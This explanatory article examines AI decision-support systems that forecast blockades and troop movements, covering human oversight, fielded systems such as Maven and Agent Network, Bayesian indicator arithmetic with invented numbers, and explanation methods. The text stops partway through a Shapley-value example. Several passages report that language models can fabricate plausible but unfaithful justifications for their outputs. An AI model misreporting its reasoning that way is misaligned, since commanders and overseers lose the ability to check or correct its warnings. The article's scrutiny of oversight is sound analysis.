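# Human judgment and explanation in military AI that predicts blockades and troop movements

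## What military decision-support AI does and what "advisory" means

A military decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker assessments, predictions or options but does not carry out the decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Older versions follow rules written by programmers, so the same input always yields the same output. Newer ones add machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from large datasets, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They combine more satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and written reports than any staff could review. Some advocates hope they will also help with the old intelligence problem of judging what the other side will do next.

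In a hypothetical case, a commander responsible for the waters around an island sees a warning on the screen that a rival navy will probably blockade the island within 30 days. The short explanation below it is that warships have left port as they did before past crises. The commander can send ships, ask for more reconnaissance, alert the government or wait. Sending ships toward the island may look to the rival like preparation for an attack, but keeping them in harbor may mean they arrive too late.

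An output is advisory if people can reject it, and do reject it when it is wrong, before it has any consequences. The commander formally makes the decision, and an organization chart can show whether the commander has the authority to reject a warning. Establishing whether people reject false warnings in practice is harder because it requires a record of how they responded to them.

### Four kinds of output

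*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these systems by function into description, prediction and prescription, which means recommendation. Execution belongs on the list as a fourth function because current products include it.

Description means collecting and presenting what sensors and reports contain, for example on a map that shows a commander which warships have left which port. The description can be wrong, since image-recognition software may label a tanker as a landing ship, but an analyst can check the photograph.

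Prediction adds a claim about something that nobody has observed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions. The time a warship would need to reach the island can be calculated from its speed and position. Whether its government will order it to stop merchant traffic depends on human choice, and CSET notes that accurate models and directly observed data are lacking for such predictions. Better data may reduce uncertainty about what an enemy will do but cannot remove it. Some predictions look like recorded facts. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly analyzed phone records in Pakistan and gave each person a score, with high scores for suspected couriers of terrorist organizations. Each score was an inference about whether the person was secretly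 a courier.

A recommendation proposes an action, such as moving a patrol squadron north or holding it back and flying more reconnaissance. It reflects a judgment about goals as well as facts, because the designers decided how much speed, fuel or the risk to civilians should count in ranking the options. A commander can therefore accept the prediction of a blockade and still reject the recommended response.

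In execution, the software puts a decision into effect, for example by sending an order to a unit. Execution falls outside decision support as defined above, but the products on sale combine the two. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) finds no single clean definition of an AI decision-support system in the literature and describes such systems by six functions: taking in data, generating insights, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that implement a decision, sharing information, and connecting directly to other military systems. Automation and direct connection lead to execution. In the paper's example, the US Army's Maven system passes target data and firing orders to artillery units once a human approves.

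Descriptions can also imply recommendations. A list of ships ranked by threat only describes them, but the ranking suggests which ships to examine first and, when time is short, which to examine at all.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each consequential step before it happens. For example, no ship sails until the commander signs. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when software redirects reconnaissance drones toward the rival's ports and an officer can countermand it. With the human out of the loop, the process runs without anyone able to intervene, and the officer might learn of the drones' new flight paths the next morning.

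People use phrases like "human in the loop" loosely. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, said that a human in the loop safeguards all the work of the command's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), he also described holding daily check-ins between agent teams and human teams and gradually choosing which tasks the agents may do alone. A daily check by itself is review after the fact, which is a weaker safeguard than approval before each step.

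Even a strict approval requirement does not ensure that the person approving can judge the recommendation well. Nadibaidze and colleagues, drawing on research into autonomous weapons, conclude that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement, and they warn that people can become rubber stamps. In the blockade case, a commander might have an hour to act on a warning when all the evidence for it is in the system that produced it. The commander would have full authority to refuse but no independent grounds for doing so. Errors are harder to catch when several programs work in sequence. If one program labels ships in satellite images, another compares their movements with earlier crises and a third drafts the options, a ship mislabeled by the first can reach the commander inside a finished recommendation, with nothing to mark the error.

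A warning can also have consequences before the commander signs an order. Staff officers who read it may cancel leave, move fuel and shift reconnaissance flights days before anyone drafts an order to sail. Allies on a shared network may do the same. None of these steps needs the commander's approval, and they all make it harder for the commander to refuse the order later. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the phrase "cascading effect" for the way logistics or intelligence software ends up shaping decisions on the use of force.

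Conversely, an output can be advisory without any approval step. Nobody has to approve a weather forecast before a ship's captain hears it, and the captain can ignore it if the sky looks different. Approval records are poor evidence of whether an output is advisory, because a commander who approves every warning may have an excellent system or may have stopped reading the warnings.

### Interpretability and explanation

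The line about ships leaving port may or may not help people inspect the system, depending on where the line came from. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its output. An explanation consists of the reasons a system or its analysts give for a particular output. A system can have either without the other. A program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed is highly interpretable because an officer can redo the calculation on paper, but it may offer no explanation. A large neural network is much harder to inspect that way, but its designers can attach a language model that writes a fluent reason for every warning.

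A commander may fully understand a model's explanation and still not know what produced the prediction. If the explanation cites ship movements, those movements may have driven the prediction, or the model may have responded mainly to a rise in radio traffic and mentioned ships because analysts often do. CSET cautions that language models can present incorrect information with confidence, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

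Official language can obscure the difference between a model whose workings officers can examine and an output with readable reasons attached. The January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense, includes Project Grant, which is meant to shift deterrence toward "dynamic pressure with interpretable results." "Interpretable results" could mean either. An officer who has only the readable reasons could easily believe that he has examined the model's workings.

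### What armed forces have fielded

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 with software to search drone video, and its main contractor is the data-analysis company Palantir. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that every US combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in a region or field) uses the system, and that the Pentagon is extending it to supply, readiness and budget data. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an October agreement opened it to all Marine commands, when only certain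 ones had access before.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, details what users see on screen. Much of this is descriptive. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with yellow boxes, and analysts review the labels. Maven also makes recommendations. Once a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks the available means of striking it, which the user can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike from the same interface, so very few steps separate the recommendation from its execution.

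There is much less public evidence of prediction. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. This is one former official's account, and helping analysts interpret intent falls short of issuing a warning with a probability and a date. The Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed lists six baseline capabilities: battlespace management, target management, planning and execution, computer-vision detections, help with disclosing intelligence to partners, and generative AI. None is named warning or forecasting. CSIS also found it unclear which language models would replace Anthropic's Claude after a contract dispute in 2026 led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop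 using it within six months.

Maven's defenders argue that the software gives people more room for judgment. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalls that 97 percent of the work once went into assembling the data and about 3 percent into analyzing it. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. Whether these savings improve judgment depends on how commanders use them. An analyst who had hours to assemble a target also had hours to notice a problem with it. If the saved time goes into more targets instead of closer scrutiny, each decision gets less attention than before. The staffing comparison doesn't show whether judgment improved, because it doesn't count the wrong suggestions that the 20 people caught.

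Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on June 25, 2026, is newer and goes further in recommending actions. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds. The release states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

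That statement rules out strikes without a human decision but leaves open much of what happens before the decision. Software that scans every feed and gives a commander a handful of options has already discarded the rest, which the commander never sees. The January strategy also gave the project a wide scope, from campaign planning to the "kill chain," the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the first uses concern military decision-making and "predictive targeting," with humans in supervisory roles. Supervision suggests a human on the loop, while being in charge of every decision suggests a human in the loop, and neither account specifies which steps need approval beforehand. "Predictive targeting" is also vague. It might mean estimating where a missile launcher will be in an hour, which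 is a very different task from estimating whether a government will order a blockade.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing and oversight of Agent Network, but a defense intelligence security official outside the program is less confident about agents in general. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the official calls tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and expects that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

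NATO (2026) announced that its own Maven system reached full technical operational capability on June 22, 2026. The system is cleared to run on the alliance's classified network, connects command-and-control systems across the alliance, and can work with models from different companies, including France's Mistral AI and the American company Meta. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, staff tested using it to automate the opposing force's responses. Generating moves for a simulated enemy resembles prediction, but those moves need only be plausible, while a warning about a real adversary has to be correct. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also list Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with tactical and strategic systems, and observe that such systems usually support targeting decisions.

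It is not publicly known whether any of these systems issues warnings like the one about the blockade. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described Maven to a House subcommittee in May 2026. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) focuses on the speed of targeting, the number of users and the fusion of data, and does not mention forecasts of an adversary's next move. Neither does the Agent Network release. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the closest published description, suggesting that a system could highlight unusual adversary behavior for a combatant commander, assess the risks and propose ways to deter the adversary. They present this as an example of what such software can do and acknowledge that classification limits what they know about current use.

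Older assessments do not settle the question. Nadibaidze and colleagues list early warning as a strategic use of these systems but found few details about any strategic use as of September 2024. *AI For Strategic Warning*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organization, concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, but added that the technology was changing rapidly. AI models have improved greatly since then, so that conclusion is only weak evidence of what current systems can do. A classified warning system could also exist without appearing in any of these documents.

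## How a blockade or troop movement is predicted

People who forecast conflicts publicly have described their methods in enough detail to show how a blockade warning would be produced. They collect data, detect changes in it, compare those changes with what is normal, combine the evidence into a probability and decide whether it justifies an alert.

### From satellite images to an alert

Most of the data used to predict a blockade concerns ships. Optical satellites photograph ports in enough detail for an analyst to count hulls, but not at night or through cloud. Radar satellites, which send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, work in both conditions, but their images take more skill to read. Merchant ships carry transponders that broadcast their identity, position and course. Warships often switch theirs off, and merchant captains sometimes do the same to hide their activities. Intercepted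 radio signals can show that a headquarters has become busier even when nobody can read the messages. Analysts also use news reports, social media and official notices to shipping. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organization, used many such sources to reconstruct a Chinese exercise around Taiwan in December 2025. Its sources included ship counts and maps from Taiwan's defense ministry, navigation warnings from China's maritime authority, and commercial ship-tracking data that showed a coast guard vessel off Pratas Island, a Taiwanese outpost.

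Analysts detect change by comparing observations of the same place at different times. Software can do this for thousands of images and pass the differences to an analyst. For the *Warning intelligence report* (2025), analysts at the defense-intelligence company Janes reviewed satellite images of 63 facilities in the Chinese military command opposite Taiwan. Eight had expanded significantly between November 2024 and May 2025, but key ports, military hospitals and logistics sites showed no significant change. The analysts concluded that the expansions alone did not indicate an invasion within the year.

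A change in military activity is hard to interpret without a baseline. Twenty warships at sea may be twice the usual number for January but half the usual number for the exercise season. The length of the comparison period also matters. A navy that has exercised heavily all year will look normal against the past 12 months but unusually active against the past ten years. *CAST methodology*, from ACLED, an organization that records political violence worldwide, describes a forecasting dashboard that displays each forecast beside a moving average. Users choose how many months the average covers, and ACLED suggests a short period where violence has recently jumped.

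Once the evidence has been combined into a probability, someone must decide how high it has to be before the commander is alerted. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a blockade would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm. At a probability of 10 percent, the expected harm is the same with or without an alert, because a one-in-ten chance of the larger harm equals a nine-in-ten chance of the smaller one. Above 10 percent, an alert is worth sending. The ratio is a political and military judgment, although it may appear on the commander's screen only as a software setting.

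### A warning in numbers

This example uses invented numbers. It starts with the base rate, which is how often an event happens in comparable periods, without taking current indicators into account. If the base rate for a blockade is 1 percent per 30 days, 100 of every 10,000 such periods will include a blockade and 9,900 will not.

Suppose that a surge of warships leaving port has a probability of 0.9 before a blockade and 0.1 otherwise, since navies also put to sea for exercises. The 10,000 periods then contain 90 surges that precede a blockade and 990 that do not. When a commander sees a surge, the probability of a blockade is therefore 90 divided by 1,080, or 8.3 percent. The surge is a good indicator, but there are so many periods without a blockade that most surges are false alarms.

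The likelihood ratio gives the same answer with less counting. It measures how much more probable an indicator is if the event is coming than if it is not, which for the surge is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, takes a simple form when the probability is written as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

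A base rate of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is again a probability of 8.3 percent.

The next report is that the rival government has requisitioned civilian ferries, which could carry troops and vehicles. Suppose this has a probability of 0.6 before a blockade and 0.03 otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 20. A program that treats the two indicators as independent multiplies the previous odds by 20 and gets 20 to 11, a probability of 64.5 percent. The commander now has a warning that a blockade is more likely than not.

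The multiplication is valid only if, among periods without a blockade, ferries are no more common during a surge than at other times. They probably are more common, because navies borrow ferries for exercises. If ferries appear in 25 percent of the surges that are only exercises, the program should divide 0.6 by 0.25 instead of 0.03. The likelihood ratio then drops from 20 to 2.4, and the probability comes to 17.9 percent. (This keeps the 0.6 by assuming that ferries are equally common before blockades with and without a surge.) Both of the original ferry figures can be correct. Ferries may appear in only 3 percent of all blockade-free periods, but about five in six of those appearances happen during exercises, when warships are at sea as well, so the program has counted much of the same evidence twice.

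Missing indicators also affect the probability. If the warships sail and nobody requisitions ferries, the probability falls from 8.3 to 4.6 percent, because a surge without ferries is more typical of an exercise. A system that leaves out the indicators it looked for and did not find will give probabilities that are too high.

The base rate affects the result as much as any indicator does, and it is hard to estimate for something that has rarely or never happened. A hundred consecutive 30-day periods without a blockade, a little over eight years, are statistically compatible with any base rate up to about 3 percent. The surge and the ferries together imply a 40 percent probability of a blockade if the base rate is 3 percent, but only 2.1 percent if it is 0.1 percent. Two analysts could agree on every satellite image and still reach estimates this far apart, for instance because one counts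 all periods since the last war and the other counts only periods of political crisis.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. About one in five of the warnings that a well-calibrated system issues at 20 percent should come true. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In the invented example, a program that answered 1 percent every month would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn the commander that the risk had risen.

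The most common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the mean of (o − p)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. In the example, a program that forecasts 64.5 percent whenever it detects a surge with ferries averages about 0.36 on those occasions, while one that forecasts the correct 17.9 percent averages about 0.15.

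A program can score well on rare events without being able to predict them. If blockades occur in 1 percent of cases, a program that always gives a probability of zero misses every blockade but gets a Brier score of 0.01, far better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a reference forecast that ignores what each question says and gives the base rate for its group of questions. Only a model that beats this reference has shown that it extracted information from the question.

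Even with the right score, a blockade model would be nearly impossible to check against its own record. In the invented figures, a surge with ferries occurs in about 3 percent of periods. Collecting 20 such cases would take more than fifty years, and 20 is still too few to tell 18 percent from 30 percent with any confidence. Developers can test the model on other regions or on related events such as border clashes, but they have to assume its accuracy carries over.

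### Analysts' indicator lists and the Taiwan Strait

In the oldest method, analysts list in advance the steps an adversary would have to take before acting, watch for those steps and judge the probability themselves. The method works best for large troop movements, because they need transport. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Devin Thorne, a threat-intelligence analyst, told a congressional commission about a Chinese military logistics report which estimated that an attack on Taiwan would require some 3,000 train trips, a million vehicle trips and more than 8,000 ship voyages. Traffic on that scale would visibly disrupt civilian transport, and Thorne expected a general mobilization order three or four months before an invasion.

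The purpose of a movement is harder to establish than the movement itself. At the same hearing, Timothy Heath, an analyst at the RAND research institute, argued that much of the evidence for Chinese war preparations was evidence of military preparedness, which armed forces maintain whether or not their leaders intend to fight. He thought the timing of an attack would be very difficult to predict. A blockade is even harder to predict because it might need little of the mobilization that Thorne described, and the ships and aircraft that would enforce it already operate around Taiwan.

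The Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 2*, written after a war game at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists separate warning signs for a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion. Before a quarantine, Chinese officials might raise alarms about biological threats or arms smuggling, and coast guard ships would gather off Taiwan's southern ports. Before a blockade, Chinese rhetoric would turn more aggressive, the navy and coast guard would take up positions east and west of the island, aircraft would fly repeated incursions, and cyberattacks would hit banks, media and government networks. Submarines and carrier groups would probably move up in support. The clearest sign of an invasion would be field hospitals, fuel convoys and engineers moving to embarkation points. The article gives no probabilities for these signs and warns that the opening moves may look like a routine large exercise.

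China's Justice Mission 2025 exercise, held on December 29 and 30, 2025, shows how serious that problem is. According to the Institute for the Study of War, it simulated a blockade of Taiwan's main ports and the interception of its energy imports. It involved 18 navy ships, 14 coast guard ships and 201 flights, 125 of which crossed the median line of the strait. Live rockets landed closer to Taiwan than in earlier drills. In the days before, coast guard ships had practiced boarding and seizing vessels in the shipping lanes to the east. Several signs on The Strategist's blockade list were present at once, including ships around the island, repeated air incursions and hostile rhetoric. On December 31, China announced that the exercise had ended successfully.

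Aircraft carriers were missing, and the institute took this as a sign that the navy was rehearsing only part of a larger operation. But Janes records that one carrier took part in the drills of April 2025 and another in those of October 2024, so their absence is a less helpful clue than it would be if carriers stayed away from every exercise.

Chinese blockade exercises have become more frequent since Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, took office in May 2024, and each one makes ship movements a weaker indicator of a real blockade. In the invented example, a surge occurred in 10 percent of blockade-free periods. If more frequent exercises raised that to 30 percent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to 3, and a surge would imply a blockade probability of only 2.9 percent. A model trained on the quieter years would still estimate 8.3 percent. A commander who has seen many exercises may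 make the opposite error and stop paying attention to ship movements, which would help a government hide blockade preparations among its exercises.

The Janes report of July 2025 is a rare public example of an indicator list used to produce numerical likelihoods. It used 11 indicators to assess the likelihood of a large-scale invasion of Taiwan within six to 12 months. Janes raised that likelihood from 5 to 7 percent, citing harsher rhetoric and more blockade-related forces in Chinese exercises. It lowered the likelihood of continued intimidation without a military operation from 75 to 70 percent. The rise from 5 to 7 percent implies a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so the analysts treated half a year of new evidence as weak. They gave weight to the absence of signs such as mobilization orders, extra recruitment or troops massing near the coast. The public version of the report gives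 no separate likelihood for a blockade and no accuracy score for earlier forecasts. One judgment every six months or so also produces far too few cases to measure calibration.

### RYaN, an indicator list with a computer model

The Soviet Union ran a much larger indicator program in the 1980s. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began an operation called RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, and Moscow sent its stations in Western capitals lists of signs to look for. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, officers were to note lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings after hours, and to watch for changes at blood-donation centers.

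Such signs have likelihood ratios close to 1, because officials also work late over budgets and cleaners turn on lights. The way Moscow collected the reports made them even weaker evidence. By Gordievsky's account, officers at the London station did not believe that an attack was coming, but they reported sightings because headquarters demanded them. Headquarters took the reports as a reason for concern and asked for more. An officer who has to find something each fortnight will send much the same reports in peacetime as before a war, so they are almost no help in judging whether a war is coming.

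The KGB also had a computer model. A 1990 review for the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the government released in 2015, describes a database of some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent, and by 1984 the result had fallen to 45. This was an estimate of relative strength, and Soviet leaders could read it as a warning only if they assumed that the United States would attack once it was far enough ahead. The model's data could not test that assumption. The model also gave no probability of an attack within a stated period, so nobody could have scored its accuracy as a forecast.

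Historians disagree about how close the fear came to causing a war, especially in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer.

### Statistical models trained on past conflicts

Statistical models use patterns in past data instead of the analyst's judgment of each indicator. Developers build a table with a row for each place in each month. The columns hold what was known at the time, such as recent deaths, population and type of government, plus the outcome some months later. The program identifies which combinations preceded violence and uses them to make forecasts from current data. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) uses two models. One estimates whether anyone will be killed in a given area and month, and the other, trained only on violent cases, estimates how many.

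The best-known public system is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. According to PRIO (2025), VIEWS produces monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. It mainly predicts the number of deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting that involves at least one government. It does not forecast blockades, and its data would record a blockade that killed nobody as zero deaths.

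Scoring these forecasts is difficult because almost all monthly death counts are zero. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that the count is zero in 87 percent of months for countries and 99 percent for grid cells about 55 kilometers wide. In an earlier competition, most models, including very sophisticated ones, did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. For the new challenge, Hegre and colleagues asked 13 teams for full probability distributions, because a single expected value hides the cases that matter most. An expected 1.2 deaths can mean a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 120. The teams had data up to April 2024 and forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

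As of February 2025, according to PRIO, no team was ahead of Conflictology, one of the organizers' own benchmarks. Mittermaier and colleagues had models close behind it on the grid. They report that their models consistently beat a set of benchmarks built from conflict history in forecasts up to a year ahead. The absolute differences in score were marginal, but their simulations suggest that small differences reflect real gains when nearly all outcomes are zero.

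VIEWS is better at identifying which countries will have the most deaths than at predicting exact numbers. PRIO reports that it identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. This is useful to an aid agency, though wars already under way make much of the list easy to guess. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts with recorded deaths from August 2024 to July 2025. At the level of grid cells, VIEWS had an average R² of 0.169, where 1 is a perfect fit and values near 0 mean almost no relation to the outcome. For countries, its typical error (the root mean squared error, which weights large misses heavily) was about 282 deaths one month ahead and 505 twelve months ahead. The paper presents a rival model, for which it reports a grid-level R² of 0.576, so its comparison needs independent confirmation.

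False alarms are another weakness of these models. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the Kenya-Somalia border in early 2023, where VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells, but only seven cells reached that level. Some common accuracy measures hide this. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) has an AUC of 0.93, meaning it ranks a violent case above a peaceful one 93 percent of the time. Its average precision, roughly the share of its warnings that are correct as the alarm threshold varies, is only 0.27. The best version of VIEWS at the time did only slightly better. When peaceful cases vastly outnumber violent ones, even a small error rate among the peaceful cases can make most warnings false. The Brier score has a similar problem. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), a no-change rule was competitive with far more complex models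 on that measure but clearly worse on others.

ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each province and country over the next six four-week periods. It does not forecast deaths or blockades. It retrains on data going back to 2018 and gives high and low estimates based on its past errors in each place. For May 2025, ACLED (2025) forecast 14,583 events worldwide. The methodology includes no overall accuracy figure, but ACLED publishes accuracy metrics with its weekly updates, and the data file for ACLED's *CAST monthly results* lists past forecasts beside the observed counts so that users can check them.

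Adding a blockade column to one of these systems would not be enough to predict blockades, because the systems' strongest predictor is recent violence in the same place. Mittermaier and colleagues note that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when fighting will break out. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* calls outbreaks in countries without recent violence the "hard problem" of the field and finds that news text helps there. A blockade of an island that has been at peace for decades is an extreme case of this problem, with very few past examples to learn from.

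### Language-model forecasters

A language model can forecast a blockade without a table of past blockades. A user can ask whether a given navy will blockade a given island before a given date, and the model will search the news, weigh what it finds and give a probability. The best systems add steps to this process. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes startups that have models from different companies research parts of a question and debate the answer. It also reports that on September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

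The main standing test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, it combines questions from prediction markets with others generated automatically from databases, including ACLED's. It converts Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, to an index on which 100 percent is perfect and 50 percent is an uninformed guess. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier assessment by the institute, gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026, the institute judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. The columnist Tim Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه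 يفعل ذلك؟*, gives the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI and 62.8 for the general public.

The human figure comes from predictions that superforecasters made in 2024. The AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that the institute expects to become less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for fall 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, also questions the comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites another of the benchmark's leaderboards, on which humans led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on prediction-market questions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where quick access to data matters more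 than judgment. That objection matters for blockades, but the Metaculus result suggests that AI forecasters are good at more than looking things up.

None of these scores measures accuracy on blockades separately. Past crises are hard to use as tests because a model's training data may include their outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) calls this leakage a persistent problem in geopolitical forecasting tests and avoids it by using a war that began after the models' training data ended. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which language models changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived, though newer models may do better. In the invented example, updating too little would leave the forecast close to 1 percent even after both the warships and the ferries had appeared.

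A commander also needs to know what will happen if the fleet sails and what will happen if it stays in port. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Forecasters consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best humans. Causal questions, such as whether sending the fleet would prevent a blockade, are harder still. Fleets tend to sail when a blockade already looks likely, so a model that has learned only from the historical record may associate sending ships with blockades, even where the ships would have prevented one.

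## How explanations of a prediction are produced and checked

When a system puts the probability of a blockade at 17.9 percent, the commander will want to know why the estimate isn't much lower or higher. To explain it, designers can build a model that people can read directly, show how much each indicator contributed to the estimate, list similar past cases, show what would have changed the estimate, or have a language model write out reasons.

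A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the model's output, whether or not the output is true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, because a fluent, persuasive explanation can still leave out the computations that influenced the output. A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but judging faithfulness requires examining the model or experimenting on it.

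### Models simple enough to read directly

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. Developers give a weight to each indicator on a short list, and the program adds up the weights of those that are present. Bayes' rule fits this format if the odds are written as log-odds (their natural logarithm), because multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio is the same as adding the ratio's logarithm to the log-odds. The invented blockade example fits on an index card. It starts at −4.60, the log-odds for a base rate of 1 percent, and adds 2.20 for the surge of warships (the logarithm of its likelihood ratio of 9) and 3.00 for the requisitioned ferries (the logarithm of 20). The total is 0.60, which corresponds to a probability of 64.5 percent. An officer can check every step, and the card is a faithful explanation because it contains the model's entire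 calculation.

The card is also wrong, because it treats the surge and the ferries as independent although navies borrow ferries for exercises. An officer who knows this can see that the card has no entry for the overlap and ask for one. But corrections like this make the model harder to read, because ten indicators form 45 pairs, any of which might overlap.

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a similar trade-off, in which rule-based systems are more predictable and easier to understand than machine learning but less useful for complex assessments with unknown variables that nobody can encode. Size can also make a simple model unreadable. The KGB's RYaN model consisted of 40,000 weighted factors, each easy to understand but too many for anyone to read through. A readable model may also depend on inputs that are hard to explain.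 If an image-recognition network counted the warships, the card shows how the count affected the prediction but not how the network arrived at it.

### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs, showing how much each raised or lowered it. It works on models too complicated to read. One common method uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) dates it to 1953 and compares the inputs to players and the prediction to a payout, which is divided according to what each player contributed. In the survey's example, a model gave a borrower a default score of 1.00 when the average was 0.53. The method attributed 0.36 of the 0.47 difference to the outstanding balance on the loan.

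The program first obtains the model's output for every combination of known inputs. It then averages how much the output changes when a given input joins each combination:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share credited to indicator i, and n is the number of indicators. The sum runs over every set S of the other indicators, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of indicators in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when it has only the indicators in S. The factorials make the result an average over all the orders in which the indicators could have arrived.

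In the blockade example, v is the log-odds of a blockade given the known indicators. The table compares the model that assumes independence with one that allows for exercises. All the numbers are invented.

| Known indicators | Model that assumes independence | Model that allows for exercises |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.60 (1.0%) | −4.60 (1.0%) |
| Surge only | −2.40 (8.3%) | −2.40 (8.3%) |
| Ferries only | −1.60 (16.8%) | −1.60 (16.8%) |
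| Surge and ferries | 0.60 (64.5%) | −1.52 (17.9%) |

Two indicators can be added in two possible orders, and each order gets a weight of one half. In the model that assumes independence, the surge contributes 2.20 whether it is added before the ferries (from −4.60 to −2.40) or after them (from −1.60 to 0.60), so its Shapley value is 2.20. By the same reasoning, the ferries' value is 3.00.

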